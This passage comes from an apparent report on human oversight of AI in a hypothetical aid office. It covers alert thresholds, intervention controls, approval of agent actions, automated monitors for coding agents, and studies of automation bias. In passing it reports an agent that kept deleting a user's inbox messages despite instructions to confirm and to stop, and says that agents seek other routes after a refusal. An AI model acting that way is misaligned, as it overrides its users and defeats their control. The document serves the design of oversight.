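A caseworker who has one of 2,000 files open cannot see the rest, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, each with its own loop.

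| Layer | Who, in the aid office | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworkers | Single recommendations, before they take effect | Override one, or halt the component |
| Systemic | An analyst, with the provider's engineers | Error and refusal rates over weeks | Correct the data, retrain the model, change the caseworkers' task |
| Compliance | The office's legal officer | Appeals, and results measured against the law and the contract | Order a correction or suspend the component |

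The layers depend on each other. A caseworker who finds her third outdated tax figure in a week can override the three refusals, but she cannot change the data the component receives. She needs a way to report the problem and somebody whose job is to respond. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found a risk that responsibility would get lost between two officially appointed overseers. The aid office can reduce this risk by naming one person to handle each kind of report.

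### Faults that appear only in the totals

Some faults, such as drift, are almost invisible in single files. Drift is a gradual change in a model's performance, often because the world no longer resembles the data it was trained on. Suppose the component's error rate rises from 5% to 7%. A caseworker who reviews 260 files a month would then find about 18 errors instead of 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the 1,300 files that the five caseworkers review between them, the count would rise from 65 to 91, and chance alone rarely produces an increase that large.

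Unequal treatment of groups is even harder to spot when reviewing individual cases. Each refusal may look defensible even if the component wrongly refuses one in ten qualified applicants from one district and one in thirty from another. The analyst needs error rates for each group. Refusal rates alone aren't enough, because the groups may differ in the share of applicants who qualify.

### Monitoring as signal detection

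Gaube and colleagues suggest treating monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates two things that are easy to confuse: how well a monitor can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and how readily it raises the alarm. The monitor can be a person or a program. Two rates describe its performance:

- **Hit rate:** *H* = wrong recommendations flagged / all wrong recommendations
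- **False-alarm rate:** *F* = right recommendations flagged / all right recommendations

The theory assumes that the monitor forms a level of suspicion about each recommendation. For right recommendations, suspicion varies around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. For wrong ones, it varies in the same way around a higher value. The distance between the two centres is the sensitivity, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"). The monitor flags everything above a decision threshold, *t*. Both follow from the two rates:

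*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *t* = −*z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so *z*(0.5) is 0.

Suppose the aid office buys an alert with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Since *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28, *d′* is about 2.12. The alert flags 80 of the month's 100 wrong recommendations and 190 of the 1,900 right ones, which makes 270 flags. Only 30% of them are real errors, even though the alert is fairly good, because right recommendations are so much more common. With an error rate of *e*, the share of real alerts is

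*eH* / (*eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*).

The head of the office might object to missing 20 errors and ask for a hit rate of 95%. The provider can reach that rate immediately by lowering the threshold. But *d′* stays the same, so the false-alarm rate rises to about 32%. The alert then flags about 696 recommendations, of which only 14% are real errors.

| Alert | Threshold | Flags a month | Real errors among them | Errors missed | Review hours |
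|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d′* 2.12, hit rate 80% | 1.28 | 270 | 30% | 20 | 135 |
| *d′* 2.12, hit rate 95% | 0.48 | 696 | 14% | 5 | 348 |
| *d′* 3, hit rate 95% | 1.36 | 262 | 36% | 5 | 131 |

The first setting requires 1.7 hours of review for each error it flags. Lowering the threshold flags 15 more errors but adds 213 hours of review, or about 14 hours for each additional error. The last row shows the alternative of giving the alert better evidence. For example, if the alert also compared the tax year with the date of the application, its *d′* might rise to 3. It would then reach the 95% hit rate with slightly less work than the original alert.

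The reviews also have to fit within the office's available hours. Reviewing the 1,100 refusals in full leaves the caseworkers 100 hours for the 900 grants. If errors are as common among grants as elsewhere, the alert flags about 122 grants at the 80% setting and about 313 at the 95% setting. Reviewing the 122 takes 61 hours, which leaves 39 for a random sample of unflagged grants. Reviewing the 313 would take 157 hours and leave no time for the random sample.

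Alerts become less useful as the component improves. If its error rate fell to 0.5%, the original alert would flag 8 wrong recommendations and 199 correct ones. A caseworker who reviews about 25 correct recommendations for every wrong one is likely to stop taking the alert seriously.

The same measure can be used to monitor the totals. The office normally sees about 275 refusals among 500 applications a week, with a standard deviation of about 11 from chance alone. If the outdated tax record causes 20 extra refusals, the total rises by 1.8 standard deviations, which could still be chance. The rise is much clearer among the 50 applicants a week who report a recent job loss. If the component normally refuses 20 of them, with a standard deviation of 3.5, the same 20 extra refusals are a rise of 5.8 standard deviations, too large to mistake for chance. But splitting the figures into groups produces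 more false alarms. An analyst who tracks 40 groups, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, will investigate two false alarms in an average week.

### Fading attention and the crash in Tempe

A human monitor's performance also depends on how long they have been watching. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention has two possible explanations. Attention may lapse, which lowers *d′*, or the watcher may come to expect nothing to happen and raise their threshold, reacting only to stronger evidence. Breaks and rotation help with lapses, while a raised threshold calls for more frequent signals, such as planted errors. An office can tell the two apart only if it records false alarms as well as misses. If both hits and false alarms fall, the threshold has probably risen.

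The Uber crash in Tempe is a standard example of failed monitoring. Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a dry, lit road at 9:58 p.m. when a car driven by its automated system hit her. According to the US investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the safety driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system had not recognised Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian and that its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the safety driver, who was distracted.

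The crash is weak evidence that attention fades over a shift, because nineteen minutes is less than half an hour and the driver had stopped trying to watch, unlike the people in the vigilance studies. It fits better with Sterz and colleagues' point that a job with too little to do invites distraction. The crash also shows why a person is a poor backup for a system's perception. A system cannot warn the driver about a danger it does not recognise, so the driver has to notice it without help.

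No caseworker in the aid office should therefore spend the day watching a refusal chart. A program can compare the figures every hour and alert a named caseworker, who does other work in the meantime. That leaves Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. The program could send a test alert every morning at nine, so that staff can tell the alarm has failed if no alert arrives. The caseworker on duty has to confirm the test, and if nobody does, the program calls a second person.

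### Four means of intervention

Article 14 of the AI Act names the means of intervention, but the Act contains few specifications on technical design, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. An office therefore has to specify for itself what each control must do.

| Means | What it must do | Who may use it | How it can fail |
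|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Take the recommendation out of the case, so that the caseworker decides from the file alone | Any caseworker | The form still opens with "refuse" already selected |
| Override | Put the caseworker's decision in place of the output in every connected system | Any caseworker, for her own files | An overnight update restores the refusal |
| Reverse | Undo a decision that has already taken effect, along with its consequences | Caseworkers for single cases, the head of the office for groups | The office corrects its own record but not the copy it sent to the housing authority |
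| Move to a safe state | Halt the component without losing applications or sending unreviewed refusals | Anyone on duty may halt it, but only the head of the office may restart it | Letters already in the queue still go out |

A caseworker can disregard a recommendation before she reads it, whereas she overrides one after she has considered it and disagrees. For example, if she knows that the component handles self-employed applicants badly, she can disregard its recommendation for such an applicant without reading it. If the office offers only an override button, she has to look at a recommendation she has good reason not to trust.

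Reversing a decision requires the most preparation, because its effects spread. By June, the March refusal may have led to a rent debt, a reminder fee and a note in another agency's file. To reverse it, the office needs a list of everyone who received the refusal. It also needs the authority to pay arrears without a new application.

The threshold for halting the component should be low. A caseworker who halts it without good reason delays some letters by a day, but if she hesitates when there is a real fault, dozens of families may get wrong refusals. Nobody should have to justify a false alarm to a manager.

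When the component is halted, the caseworkers have to take over its work. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) analysed how such handovers between machines and people go wrong in nuclear plants in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*. For example, the machine may alert the person too late, or the person may take over without knowing the state of the process, or start a takeover and not finish it. In 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant, led to a rapid rise in power within about 40 seconds.

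The aid office has more time, but its halt can also be incomplete, for example if the component stops while the mailing software keeps working through its queue. A halt also creates a backlog, because about 500 applications arrive each week and the caseworkers can fully review only 325, which leaves about 175 more applicants waiting each week. The office should decide in advance which applicants go first, such as those with an eviction notice, and how long it can keep the component switched off.

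### When nobody can react in time

A person can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm occurs.

Suppose the hourly check finds a jump in refusals. The caseworker on duty sees the alert within two hours, then takes another hour to read a few files and a minute to halt the component. With the wait for the hourly check, the response takes up to about four hours. If the letters go out at midnight, that is fast enough for a jump that begins at noon, but not for one that begins at ten in the evening.

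The office can give people time to intervene by holding every refusal letter until noon the next day, since getting people to react faster is rarely the solution. It can also set an automatic limit that halts the component as soon as refusals pass a fixed number, and then have a person investigate. In both cases people still exercise control, by choosing the limit beforehand and reviewing what happened afterwards. Like any other alert, such a limit produces hits and false alarms, so somebody has to set its threshold deliberately.

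In Tempe, the driver had only seconds to intervene. If the car had been designed to brake on its own in an emergency, braking would not have depended on where the driver was looking.

### Agents that act in many steps

The aid office's component produces one recommendation per application. An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a mailbox or a payment program. Suppose the office adds twenty agents to collect documents, update files and prepare letters, and each takes 300 actions a day. Approving all 6,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours a day, but the five caseworkers together have about 32 hours a day for review. Watching the agents live would be no more practical, because together they would act every 4.8 seconds on average over an eight-hour day.

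An instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable stop works from outside the agent, by cutting off its access to the mailbox or the payment program. The office then has to find out what the agent left half done, such as a letter announcing a payment nobody has set up.

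### How often people approve actions unread

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from software development, where agents are already common. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

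A test with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because the company offers an automated check as the alternative. People who click quickly may also reach fifty requests sooner, which could account for part of the decline. But even the early rate of 17% is too low for user approval to serve as a safeguard.

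Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Fewer said this about reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) or accessing the internet and outside services (36%). Developers who knew of a past incident were more likely to say they often approved actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

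Part of the problem is the information people are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. The paper gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. People do object when they have something to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands.

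### Fewer and better approvals

An office can cut the 50 hours by asking for approval only where the consequences are serious, limiting what agents can do, or having an automated monitor screen the actions.

Approval by consequence sorts actions by the harm they could do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can read freely and edit files inside the user's project without approval. Edits elsewhere need approval, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permissions. Suppose 5,000 of the aid office's 6,000 daily actions only read information, 880 change drafts that the office can restore, and 120 send letters, change payments or delete records. Approving only the last 120, at two minutes each, takes four hours. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that approval requests also show whether the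 user can undo the action.

Someone has to decide which actions need approval, and users may not want to commit to rules in advance. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. In the second group, a model referred only the doubtful actions to the user. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

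| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who still approved 46% of them. Some of these actions were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so an approval was not always a mistake. The head of the aid office should set firm rules and use "ask" only where a caseworker has something to judge.

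Permission limits need no attention while the agents work. If an agent has no access to the payment program, it cannot change a payment, however persuasive its request. But limits don't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. An agent allowed to edit case files could fill in a missing income figure with a guess. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can respect every permission and still exceed the task, and that they look for another route after a refusal.

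Automated monitors can read every action. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as the only approach that could combine few interruptions with high security, and found no product that used it. In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for Claude Code on several of its plans. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers blocked six. Adding routine human approval to the monitor would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

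Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the monitor, which worked in two stages. A quick filter missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examined whatever the filter had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a figure based on only 52 real cases. *d′*, which measures how well the monitor separates dangerous actions from harmless ones, rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage did more than move the threshold for blocking. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

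When this monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it must stop and ask a person. If the agent reaches either limit while running unattended, the process ends, which is a simple form of safe state. With the same false-alarm rate, the monitor would mistakenly block the aid office's agents about 24 times a day, and most of these blocks would never reach a caseworker.

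The three methods fail in different ways, so the office should combine them. Agents get no access to payments, a monitor screens their remaining actions, and caseworkers approve letters and deletions. For each letter, caseworkers see the full text and the supporting page of the file instead of a one-line request. Experienced Claude Code users seem to come to divide the work in a similar way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

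## How people come to rely too much on a system

The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment could have read each one. People in offices, cockpits and hospitals also stop checking a system once it has been right for long enough, often without noticing that they have stopped.

### Why people check less

A caseworker in the aid office who fully reviews 260 files a month gets through about 13 a day. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, roughly half of her days contain no wrong recommendation. Even if she catches every error, she spends ten hours reviewing files for each one she finds, and nine and a half of those hours change nothing. She also has to answer applicants' calls and send letters on time, and she sees the result of that work the same day. Moving a few minutes from checking to the phone does no visible harm on most days, so the following week she can easily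 move a few more.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two kinds of over-reliance, complacency and automation bias, and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias depends on similar attentional processes, and neither training nor instructions prevented it in the studies they reviewed. They therefore treat the two as overlapping results of how the person, the situation and the system interact.

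Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If the component's error rate fell to 0.5%, finding one error would take 100 hours, and the head of the office could sensibly decide to check fewer files. Checking less becomes complacency if the component is less reliable than the caseworker thinks, for example because it has got worse since she formed her opinion of it.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people under a heavy workload may stop tracking how well a system performs and keep using their earlier estimate, because tracking also takes attention. This is a conjecture, since participants in the experiment had only one task, classifying vessels. If it is right, drift would be more dangerous, because a busy caseworker would be slow to notice that a system's error rate had risen from 5% to 7%.

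People are only somewhat more alert with an unreliable system than with a reliable one. In an experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Most of this research concerns fast work, such as flying. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, considers nuclear safety review, which is slow and full of documents, like the work of the aid office. Reviewers with more time feel less pressure to take shortcuts, but they also have months to form habits. Stein warns that a review aid that is 95% accurate, as the office's component is, may cause its worst failures after users have learned that they usually don't need to check its output. The warning rests mainly on evidence from medicine, aviation and the military, because few regulators use such aids yet.

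### Errors of omission and errors of commission

Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output even though other evidence contradicts it, as when the caseworker reads the dismissal letter and still refuses the woman.

The first kind could arise from the office's alert, which at its original setting fails to flag 20 wrong recommendations a month. These are about one in 87 of the 1,730 files without a flag, so a missing flag is good evidence that a recommendation is right. But a caseworker who takes it as proof lets all 20 through.

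AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that used eye-tracking cameras to measure mammogram readers' errors of omission. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. When the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% without it.

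The readers also looked slightly less closely at the unmarked cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, each slightly shorter. This alone seems unlikely to have caused the drop of 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it. With only 14 such cases and ten readers, the size of the drop is uncertain.

To illustrate errors of commission, Stein describes flight simulator experiments in which pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, even though they had said beforehand that they would not. An office therefore learns little by asking its caseworkers whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. Adding a colleague may not reduce errors, because teams in other experiments were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had not flagged.

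### Measuring appropriate reliance

Since a high rate of agreement does not prove over-reliance, a better measure looks only at cases where the person and the AI would decide differently and one of them is right. Chanda and colleagues used two such rates in their study of 46 physicians and a dermatology assistant:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = own wrong answers that the person corrected / own wrong answers where the AI was right
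- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = own right answers that the person kept / own right answers where the AI was wrong

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. A person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the reverse.

The assistant, CORA, searches medical texts and cites passages to support its answer. The physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before giving their own final answer. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of these. In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31.

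RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%  and  RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

The physicians did not follow CORA blindly. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% mainly because they had far more chances to gain from its advice than to lose. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 cases. CORA was wrong in 17 of these and had agreed with their right answer in the other six.

If they had given up all 48 right answers when CORA contradicted them, their accuracy would still have risen to 78.4%. An office that tracks only accuracy could therefore see it improve even if its staff had stopped resisting wrong advice altogether.

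### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Chanda and colleagues found that both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| RSR | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When citations seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had some reason to trust the citations. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% when most did not. But a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

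The same could happen with the woman's application. Suppose the screen shows "refuse" with a link to her tax record. The record is genuine and confirms that her income was above the limit, but it covers last year. A caseworker who checks it would become more confident in a wrong refusal.

The 8 in 23 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated its sources more favorably. Because all the physicians saw citations, the study cannot show how they would have treated the same answers without them.

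RAIR and RSR also help to explain the catch rate *c* and the false override rate *f*, which determine whether review reduces errors. Let *a* be the share of the component's wrong recommendations that caseworkers would decide correctly on their own, and *b* the share of its right ones that they would get wrong. Then, approximately,

*c* = *a* × RSR  and  *f* = *b* × (1 − RAIR).

Suppose the office could review all 2,000 files. On their own, the caseworkers would correctly decide 90 of the 100 files that the component gets wrong, and wrongly decide 95 of the 1,900 that it gets right. If they reacted to its recommendations at the physicians' overall rates, they would remove 58 errors and add 34, a net gain of 24. If every recommendation came with a source that seemed to support it, and the caseworkers reacted as the physicians did, they would remove 31 errors and add 22, a net gain of nine.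 In that case 69 wrong recommendations would go through instead of 42, even though the caseworkers knew the rules just as well.

### What wrong advice does to experts

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

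| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the suggestions were right, but by 26 points when they were wrong. An office whose AI component is usually right may therefore be unable to tell from ordinary results which caseworkers can still judge a file for themselves. However, the radiologists never worked without suggestions, so part of the drop in accuracy when the suggestions were wrong may reflect the loss of useful advice.

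*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary reference works. One group received unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

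About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specified a score that gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps, so wrong advice affected more than the final answer. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases would differ by about 28 points. Because every participant had the training, the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but not whether training made them less vulnerable.

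Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) added time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images, the experts had ten seconds. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

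In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of a cutoff on which a treatment decision might depend. In 29 others, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The AI therefore caused more errors than it corrected at the cutoff, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with AI. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because no group repeated the task without AI.

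These harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's figure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In the aid office, time pressure comes from the number of files, which may affect people differently from a countdown.

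### What predicts over-reliance

The largest of these experiments tested several possible causes at once. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had written these figures themselves. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong.

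Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they missed more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was similar in both groups, at 66% to 68%. The aid office would create the same imbalance in effort if caseworkers could approve a recommendation with one click but had to write a page to override it.

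Some errors were also much harder to recognise than others. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be recognised only by someone who understood the rules. The error in the woman's file combines the last two kinds. Anyone can see that the tax record is from last year, but only someone who knows that current income counts will realise this matters.

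Attitude was the strongest predictor. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but this reduced their accuracy only a little because most of the suggestions were wrong.

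The result could reverse in the aid office. A sceptical caseworker might catch 70% of wrong recommendations and wrongly override 5% of right ones, while a trusting colleague catches 50% and wrongly overrides 2%. If four in seven of 2,000 recommendations were wrong, the sceptic would catch 229 more errors than the colleague and wrongly override 26 more right recommendations. With the office's 100 wrong recommendations out of 2,000, the sceptic would catch 20 more errors but wrongly override 57 more right recommendations, so hiring sceptics would not reduce mistakes everywhere.

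It is also unclear how people's attitudes to AI affect their behaviour. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, describe an earlier experiment that gave clinicians wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy equally in both cases. The opposite effects of scepticism and enthusiasm about AI may have cancelled out, or people may defer to any advice that looks competent.

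Experience usually gives people some protection. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors went along with wrong AI labels in 66% of cases and online workers in 75.5%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, when the AI wrongly marked a blood vessel as abnormal, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. However, the study had only nine readers, and Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the AI's advice was wrong.

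An older mammography study that Roy and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern. Software that marked suspicious areas raised detection by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest. This may partly be because the strongest readers had more right answers to begin with. That study also measured skill directly, while the others mostly grouped people by experience or profession, and a person can have one without the other. Long service gives the aid office a reason to expect that staff will be less prone to over-reliance, but the office would still need to test this.

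In the annotation experiment, whether people first saw three wrong suggestions or three right ones made no measurable difference to how they behaved later. Earlier research had found that people rely more on a system if they see its strengths first, but three examples may be too few to change someone's existing opinion of AI. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not measurably improve accuracy either. Stein, by contrast, cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while merely complying with procedures did not reduce errors.

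### Under-reliance and its cost

People can also rely on a system too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants received advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time, but their own accuracy was 64%. On average, they underestimated the AI and believed they could outperform it.

In the CORA study, under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance. Physicians kept 61 wrong answers that CORA would have corrected, and lost 17 right answers by following it. The problem was worst when no citation seemed supportive. In those cases, only CORA was right 50 times and only the physician was right 25 times. The physicians' caution protected them from almost all of CORA's wrong answers in this group, but it also led them to keep their own wrong answer in 33 of the 50 cases where only CORA was right. Under-reliance also helps explain why, in the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did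 so much better than the physicians who had access to it.

In the aid office, under-reliance mostly affects the 1,900 correct recommendations. A caseworker who distrusts the component may refuse a grant to a family it correctly recommended, and the office will find the mistake hard to notice because the refusal looks like careful work. She may also spend half an hour re-examining a file that needed five minutes, leaving less time for the files where her judgement would help.

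The office can measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately only if caseworkers sometimes record their own decision before they see the recommendation. Otherwise nobody knows what they would have decided without it.

### From the laboratory to daily work

Wrong advice was much more common in these experiments than it is in the aid office.

| Setting | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
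| Beck and colleagues, last seven tables | 57% |
| Qazi and colleagues, group with inserted errors | 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, last 40 mammograms | 30% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% |
| Aid office | 5% |

Researchers need errors to be frequent because they have their participants for only about an hour. Planted errors provide good evidence of cause. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to the two groups, so the wrong advice is the best explanation for the lower scores. But the share of errors that people miss in an experiment poorly predicts the share they will miss at work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes this point about the mammography figures because the AI was simulated.

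Several differences between the experiments and real casework suggest that the experiments underestimate the problem. People detect fewer failures when a system fails less often, and a caseworker has months to get used to correct recommendations. Most participants in these experiments also had only one task, while a caseworker has several competing for her attention, the condition under which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

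Other differences suggest the opposite. A radiologist who misreads a test image harms no patient, whereas a caseworker knows that a family's rent may depend on her decision. She can also learn where the component tends to fail, such as with self-employed applicants. Participants who use an unfamiliar system for an hour have little chance to learn this. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences in an office that awards aid.

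The number of wrong decisions also depends on how many errors the component makes. If its error rate fell to 0.5% and the caseworkers stopped catching any errors, ten wrong recommendations a month would go through. At an error rate of 5%, caseworkers who caught 70 of the 100 errors and made none of their own would still let 30 through. A more accurate system can therefore lead to fewer wrong decisions even if the people overseeing it become complacent.

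But if all ten errors affect people who have just lost their jobs, the component will wrongly refuse the same group every month. The office should therefore look at the error rate for each group before it accepts less checking in exchange for a better component.

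## Arranging review so that people judge for themselves

Caseworkers may rely less on the component's recommendation if they record their own decision before seeing it, though the evidence for this is weaker than the method's popularity suggests.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In a judgement-first review, the software hides the recommendation when a caseworker opens the file of the woman who lost her job. He records "grant" or "refuse" and the page he based his decision on, and only then sees what the component recommends. He can still change his decision, but the software keeps both versions. If he wrote "grant, page six" because of the dismissal letter on that page, he needs a reason to disregard the letter before changing his decision to "refuse".

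Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, an interruption designed to make people think analytically instead of going with their first impression. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

In the standard experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

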